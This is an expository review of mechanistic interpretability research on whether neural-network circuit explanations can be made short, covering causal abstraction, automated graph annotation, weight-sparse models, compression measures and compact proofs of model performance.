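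The two positions are closer than they seem, because both exclude irrelevant details and what is relevant depends on the question. Half of the 26 heads are enough to match GPT-2 small's average performance closely, so the other half add little to an explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". But the negative name movers are relevant to why the preference isn't stronger, and the backup heads are relevant to why it persists when the name movers are removed. A circuit explanation may be long because it answers several questions, and a reader with only one of them can then skip much of it.

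Backup heads also show that ablation doesn't always identify what makes a difference in Strevens' sense. Removing the name movers has little effect because the backup heads compensate. But Strevens' rule concerns the process that actually took place, and in the intact model the name movers produce much of the result. A description that left them out would no longer imply that result. A researcher who dropped every component with a small ablation effect could therefore end up with a shorter but incorrect explanation.

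Neither position makes length itself a fault. For Strevens, an explanation with 300 nodes is poor only if it contains parts that make no difference. For Craver and Kaplan, it could be better than a shorter one and still be harder to use. The disagreement affects how researchers should handle large graphs. If Strevens is right, removing irrelevant parts improves the explanation itself. On Craver and Kaplan's view, removing relevant parts just to help the reader is a practical compromise.

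### Are neural networks too complicated?

The strongest argument from complexity is about neural networks in general. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that researchers can write and understand a program of under 100 lines that learns to recognise objects. Researchers also have every weight of the trained network, yet no one Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They think that meaningful understanding, at least so far, requires a compact description.

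Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules can never lose. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognise objects or use language to be more like Go, because so much of what these networks have learned is a collection of particular facts. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song, and nobody could work this out from a general principle. Attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had generally stopped at about 100,000 parameters, and even these smaller networks weren't understandable.

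This is a good argument against a short description of everything a network can do, but a much weaker one against an explanation of one behaviour, because a network's knowledge of balloons may have nothing to do with how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn instead, since the learning rules, architecture and training objective are all compact. That kind of understanding helps people build new networks, but it wouldn't explain why GPT-2 small relies more on a name's position than on the name itself.

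Lillicrap and Kording also reject a comparison with gases, in which a few quantities such as temperature can replace a description of every molecule. Gas molecules are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique. But units that differ can still have simple joint activity. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections restrict its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers can describe a state that would otherwise take 5,000. This was a simple linear network, and a language model is unlikely to be so orderly throughout.

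Training sometimes also makes a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to handle new ones well. Its internal complexity usually falls during this change, apparently because the network replaces the memorised examples with a more general method. This suggests that a compact explanation may exist when a task has a general solution, but it gives no reason to expect one for facts that a network can only memorise, such as facts about balloons.

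Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic, although they argue that safety requires knowing how an AI system works "as a whole". By this they mean knowing how its main working parts are organised, not the value of every parameter. They answer the objection that large models are hopelessly complex by pointing out that the same patterns can recur many times within a network and that a fairly abstract description is often enough.

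The circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier, has about 50,000 parameters in five layers, but the researchers who found it, including Chris Olah, could describe it in a few sentences. Early units detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Lillicrap and Kording had suggested that a useful description would let people construct a network without training it. The description of the curve circuit meets that standard on a small scale, although detecting curves is an unusually regular task.

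In another of their examples, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers discovered neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict the mistake without knowing how the rest of the model works, and making such predictions is one of the abilities on Hills' list. But nobody could have known in advance that these were the neurons to look for. Kästner and Crook's demand for knowledge of the whole therefore makes more sense as advice about where researchers should look than as a condition on what each person has to grasp.

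In a May 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that such successes will extend to the most capable models. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would be about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if such compression were possible, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model in the first place.

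This argument assumes that the explanation has to fit in short-term memory, which is the point in dispute. It also treats an explanation as a replacement for the model, but the few sentences about curves don't specify 50,000 parameters, and the researcher who rebuilt the circuit had to supply a lot of knowledge that they leave out. A short explanation can be useful to someone who already knows a lot, as a short summary of a proof is useful to a mathematician.

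Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that we learn more from how the parts are organised than from the individual parts. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. Their argument counts more against using small units than against explaining a model by its parts. In a comment under the article, a researcher signing as John reports a similar result with a language model trained further on the writings of Marcus Aurelius. Removing 13 of 15 individual features barely changed the model's predictions, but three of the five groups of features that were active together had effects two to seven times as large as the best single feature. The comment gives few details, but it suggests that the same methods can yield larger and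 more useful units.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that researchers merely assume that AI systems reason in ways people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this is a conjecture, which they call Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. The curve circuit is evidence for the conjecture in one favourable case. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a less favourable case, a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Researchers spent months of intensive work finding the components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

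The most serious objection to relying on a general pattern concerns unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity may exist to deal with situations that no simple rule covers, and an AI system is often dangerous in these situations. A reader who knows only the general pattern can't predict what the model will do in them. But a graph that included every exception would not necessarily help, since the reader would also have to know which exception applied. A mechanic can look up a rare fault in a thousand-page manual because it is organised by symptom, and researchers have yet to produce anything comparable for a large language model.

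## Shortening a circuit explanation and what it costs

The most direct reply to the argument from size is to make the explanation smaller. Researchers can prune nodes from a graph, merge nodes into supernodes, or train a network whose circuits are small to begin with. But a short explanation can be wrong about the network or omit the part that matters, so researchers need to test what is lost with each method.

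### When many components may count as one

It is easy to group 20 features and label them "Texas". The theory of causal abstraction defines when such a grouping is justified. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a low-level model, whose variables might be the activities of neurons, with a high-level model that has fewer variables. Each high-level variable stands for a cluster of low-level ones, and the high-level model leaves out any low-level variable outside the clusters. The grouping is justified if changing a cluster in the network always has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the high-level model.

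Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, as defined in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They run the network on one input but replace a cluster's activity with the activity it had on another input. They then make the same replacement in the summary and check whether its output still agrees with the network's.

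Suppose a summary adds three numbers in two steps, first computing S = a + b and then outputting S + c. Network 1 has components u = a, v = b and w = c, and outputs u + v + w. A researcher proposes to treat u and v together as S. If the input is 1, 2, 3 and S is replaced with its value from the input 4, 5, 6, the summary outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The same replacement in the network sets u to 4 and v to 5 and leaves w at 3, so the network also outputs 12. The two agree for any other numbers too, so a reader can ignore u and v and think only about their sum.

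Network 2 has two components, u = a and v = b + c, and outputs u + v. Like Network 1, it gives the right total for every input. But if a researcher again treats u and v together as S and makes the same replacement, u becomes 4, v becomes 11 and the output is 15, while the summary still gives 12. The grouping fails because v includes c, which the summary keeps separate. A summary that added b and c first would pass if v alone were treated as its intermediate step.

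*Finding Alignments* describes a similar counterexample in which a network has perfect accuracy but its proposed grouping fails under interchange interventions. So a summary can predict every ordinary output and still be wrong about how the network computes them.

Groupings can also be partly right. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one score, the proportion of interchange interventions on which the network and the summary agree. For the failed grouping in Network 2, they agree only when both inputs have the same c. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, this happens one time in ten, so the grouping scores 10% even though the summary gets every answer right when there is no intervention.

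The strict definition requires agreement for every input and every intervention, which nobody can check in a large language model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each match only as evidence for the grouping.

A grouping can also work for changes to the whole group but not for changes to only some of its members. Someone could summarise GPT-2 small's name movers and backup name movers as a single component that copies the right name. A reader couldn't tell from that summary that ablating the three name movers reduces the model's logit difference by only 5%. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes an extension of the theory, introduced by Massidda and colleagues in 2023, that handles changes to only part of a cluster. Without such an extension, a reader can't use the grouping to answer questions about individual members.

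### Automated grouping

Annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a pipeline that uses a language model to group and label the graph's features instead. The main test used 100 prompts like "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about American states and half about countries. A good grouping should include a group for the step that the prompt doesn't mention, such as Texas. The pipeline found this group in 97 of the 100 graphs. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the last pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made that answer more likely.

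Those graphs were easy cases, with only about 40 to 80 features left after heavy pruning. On 15 larger graphs that people had also annotated, the pipeline put an average of 207.5 features into 8.3 groups, while people had put 33.7 features into 6.6. A reader of the pipeline's version has only slightly more labels to remember, but each label hides the detail of about 26 features on average, rather than about five.

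The pipeline does not use the graph's edges or each feature's layer and position in the text. In arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about. The language model is also instructed to discard groups with no clear connection to the reasoning or the predicted answer. This makes the diagram tidier but could remove an unexpected cause. An annotator following that rule might well have discarded a group for "the keys" in the sentences about Mary and John, although that object was associated with most of GPT-2 small's failures.

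Automation can also help people decide which graphs to read. The same researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model choose ten for review, and found two interesting. In one, the model under study completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, perhaps because the model was about to name a river.

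*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they behave on additional prompts. On the Dallas prompt, one feature seemed to respond to the word "is". On the additional prompts, it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", whichever came just before "capital", so the method labels it "say capital". Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, then merge features that share both. A reader who doubts a grouping can look up the rule that produced it, which isn't possible when a language model chose the grouping.

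The graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features. The method put 458 of them into eight groups and left out the rest, which gave a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human annotator used only 21 features in five groups, which gave scores of 0.70 and 0.30.

Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" when the prompt was about a city in another state. They suppressed the groups for the original city, state and capital, and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states when they amplified the automated groups and for 38 when they amplified the human ones. Random features never worked, and features chosen only by their influence worked for at most six states. The labels therefore correspond to something in the model. The human annotator's 21 features also changed the answer nearly as often as the much larger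 automated set, although they account for far less of the path from prompt to output.

This test is more lenient than an interchange intervention. Birardi and Paulo amplified features far beyond their normal activity, tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, and searched for a better strength when the default failed. Even so, the success rate varied from 77.8% for questions about book authors to 18.9% for questions about painters' first names. Success means that a group can push the model towards an answer, but a summary may still fail to predict what the group does at its usual strength.

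As the two graphs for the Copenhagen prompt suggested, a cross-layer transcoder may shorten an explanation before anyone groups anything. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. For example, if "Dallas" activates "Texas" and "Texas" activates "Austin", the graph might instead show separate arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Dallas" to "Austin". This graph would be easier to read, but a reader would wrongly predict that suppressing "Texas" has no effect on "Austin".

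### Training networks with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues simplified the network instead of the explanation. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=". For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it to a fixed standard.

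The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Both models' circuits had to meet the same standard, so the difference in size doesn't come from explaining less.

In a network with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such networks ever to match the most capable models. Barez and colleagues still described both size and cost as obstacles in November 2026.

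Gao and colleagues also warn that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". To find out whether people could understand the circuits, they worked through three by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. The other 32 may matter on other texts, so a complete explanation of the circuit doesn't fully explain its components.

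When Gao and colleagues announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale. He presumed the circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's record of the mark from double to single, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and don't show how much of the dense model's own method a bridge preserves.

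Later studies disagree about how far to trust the small circuits. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but also reports evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* is more favourable. It describes an automated test of whether individual weights are understandable on all the training data, not just on one task, and concludes, as its title says, that they are. Both could be right, because a search could pick out the wrong set of weights for a task even if each weight had a clear meaning.

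Readability can also influence which network researchers study. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a model with 75% of its weights set to zero for its main comparison, partly because this level gave readable graphs. That is sensible for an experiment, but a conclusion about that model may not hold for denser ones.

### Counting bits instead of nodes

If the number of nodes is only a proxy, a better measure might be the length of the whole description. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activity to a friend who has a dictionary of its features. For each token, the message states which features are active and how strongly. Its length in bits is at most about

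active features × (bits for each strength + log₂ of the number of features in the dictionary).

For one layer of GPT-2, they use a dictionary of 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. Each active feature takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the features, because they reproduce the activity only approximately.

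At the other extreme, the dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would then be active, but identifying it among so many would take about 2,000 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied by 7 where their formula adds 7.) An explanation with one active feature can therefore be longer than one with 65.

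The same thing can happen with only two facts. Suppose A and B are independent and each is true half the time. With one feature for each fact, one feature is active on average and the description takes 2 bits. With separate features for "only A", "only B" and "both", the average number of active features falls to 0.75, but the description takes 2.43 bits. A method that only minimizes the number of active features would select the longer description.

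Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the measure on images of handwritten digits. The features looked like whole digits from the data when very few were active at once, and like small fragments or dots when many were. In the shortest description, they looked like pen strokes, which can combine into many digits. This is encouraging because people would probably describe digits in much the same way.

However, the measure suits someone who uses the same dictionary many times. At 7 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 features with 768 numbers each takes about 134 million bits, which is about 0.13 bits per token when spread over a billion tokens. Someone who reads a single graph can't spread the effort of learning its labels over other graphs, so learning them may be most of the work.

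Ayonrinde and colleagues also require "independent additivity", which means the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Name movers and their backups don't meet this requirement. Without independent additivity, a reader would have to consider how every combination of features behaves, and a short message could be as hard to understand as the original activity.

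### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the network. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a list of four integers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP blocks, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Someone who doesn't understand a network can still prove its accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible lists.

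The explanation of these networks is short. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and it copies whatever it attends to. This allows a shorter proof, because if the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on many others, which then don't need checking. Even shorter proofs replace some of the network's tables of numbers with simple approximations. To keep these proofs valid, Gross and colleagues assume that whatever the approximations leave out hurts the network's performance as much as possible.

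They devised 102 proof strategies, four of which appear below. The times assume one arithmetic operation a second without a break.

| Proof | Operations | Time by hand | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 4.5 million years | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | just over a year | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation more fully | 2²¹ | 24 days | 70.2% |
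| The same, with a cruder way of bounding errors | 2²¹ | 24 days | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the guarantee changes. The first reduction makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. A little understanding of the network thus saves an enormous amount of work, but leaving out the remaining details weakens the guarantee considerably.

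The guarantee depends on how closely the network fits the simplified description, as well as on the proof's length. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found stronger guarantees for networks with a closer fit. A neat but slightly wrong explanation therefore gets a weaker guarantee, whereas an average over ablations might not reveal the error. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this reason, as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

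The main obstacle is noise. The size of each number almost entirely explains the table that determines what the head attends to, and ignoring everything else causes only a small error. But that table is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. In the actual network the errors don't build up this way, but the researchers knew of no short reason why, and they suspect that often there isn't one. A person can know how these networks find the largest number and still need a long calculation to prove that nothing else interferes.

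*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the method to the MLP block in small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had explained how these networks add but had treated that block as a black box. The paper explains what the block computes and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to construct such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that learns one set of features for many layers at once. The resulting guarantees are meaningful for single MLP blocks but not yet for a whole model. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron together. Penalizing these overlaps when training the crosscoder helps. When only the strongest feature was kept at each neuron, a crosscoder trained this way retained about 60% of an MLP block's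 performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. But a stronger penalty made the crosscoder reproduce the network's activity less accurately.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead presents algorithms that find circuits in image models and prove that each circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a range of inputs. The algorithms can also guarantee that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it cannot be shortened further by removing parts under the same conditions. A minimal circuit may still have hundreds of components.

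### Whether a short explanation has to exist

All these methods assume that there is something shorter to find. A simple counting argument shows that for most things there isn't. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. A description that saves more than 10 bits has at most n − 11 bits, and the number of such descriptions is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each description can pick out only one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that short, whatever language the descriptions are in.

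The argument also applies to graphs. A graph of 300 nodes has 44,850 pairs of nodes, so it takes 44,850 bits to record which pairs are connected. Fewer than one in 1,024 of the possible patterns can be described in 44,839 bits or fewer. If circuits were random patterns of connections, hardly any would have a useful summary.

But trained networks are not random strings, because training adjusts their initially random weights to fit data that is full of regularities. The networks that find the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 weights each, and a short program could reproduce them all by generating the lists and repeating the training from the same starting point. The program therefore describes the networks very briefly, but it does not explain how a trained network finds the largest number, so a very short description may not be a useful explanation.

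There is also evidence that training can concentrate a behaviour in a few places. *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that ablating a single attention head caused at least 80% of the possible damage to indirect object identification in three Qwen2.5 models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters. On a copying task, the Qwen2.5 models needed between two and six ablations for the same damage, while two larger models from the Pythia family needed 22 and 28. This counts against the idea that a network's behaviour is always spread out without any pattern. But a behaviour can take more heads to explain than to break, because removing one necessary head can stop it without showing how the rest of the computation works.

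A better reply to the counting argument is that it concerns exact descriptions, whereas explanations can be approximate. Nobody can shorten a typical string of a million random digits, but "about a tenth of the digits are sevens" is a short, true description of it. The account of the head that copies the largest number is also approximate, since it leaves out most of the information in the weights, but it still predicts nearly all the answers.

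Whether a useful short explanation exists depends on how much error the reader can accept. A guarantee about every input has to cover the noise and any exceptions to the general rule, and those may have no short description. Gao and colleagues think more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Failing to find a short explanation wouldn't prove this, however, because no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary string.

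### Several short explanations of one network

Even when a short explanation exists, it may not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit inside it, and they found 85 that gave the right answer every time. When they interpreted each neuron as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

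Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and accept either. They found both algorithms in the same network, in 159 places in total, and each one passed every interchange intervention they used. So even when a grouping passes the test used to justify it, a different grouping may pass too.

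The problem became worse as networks grew: when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that an explanation should be rejected just for having one more node than a completely different one. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

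These networks are far simpler than language models, and most of them performed only one task. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. A language model uses its components for many tasks, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations. But the two circuits for indirect object identification shared only 96 of their more than 1,100 edges, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear in larger models.

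Whether this matters depends on the reader's goal. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only needs to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that reliably lets them do so. Someone who wants to know which steps the network actually takes needs more evidence. They suggest stricter tests based on the full theory of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. Such tests could rule out some rival explanations, but those that pass may well be longer, because they have to cover parts of the network that a short explanation omits.
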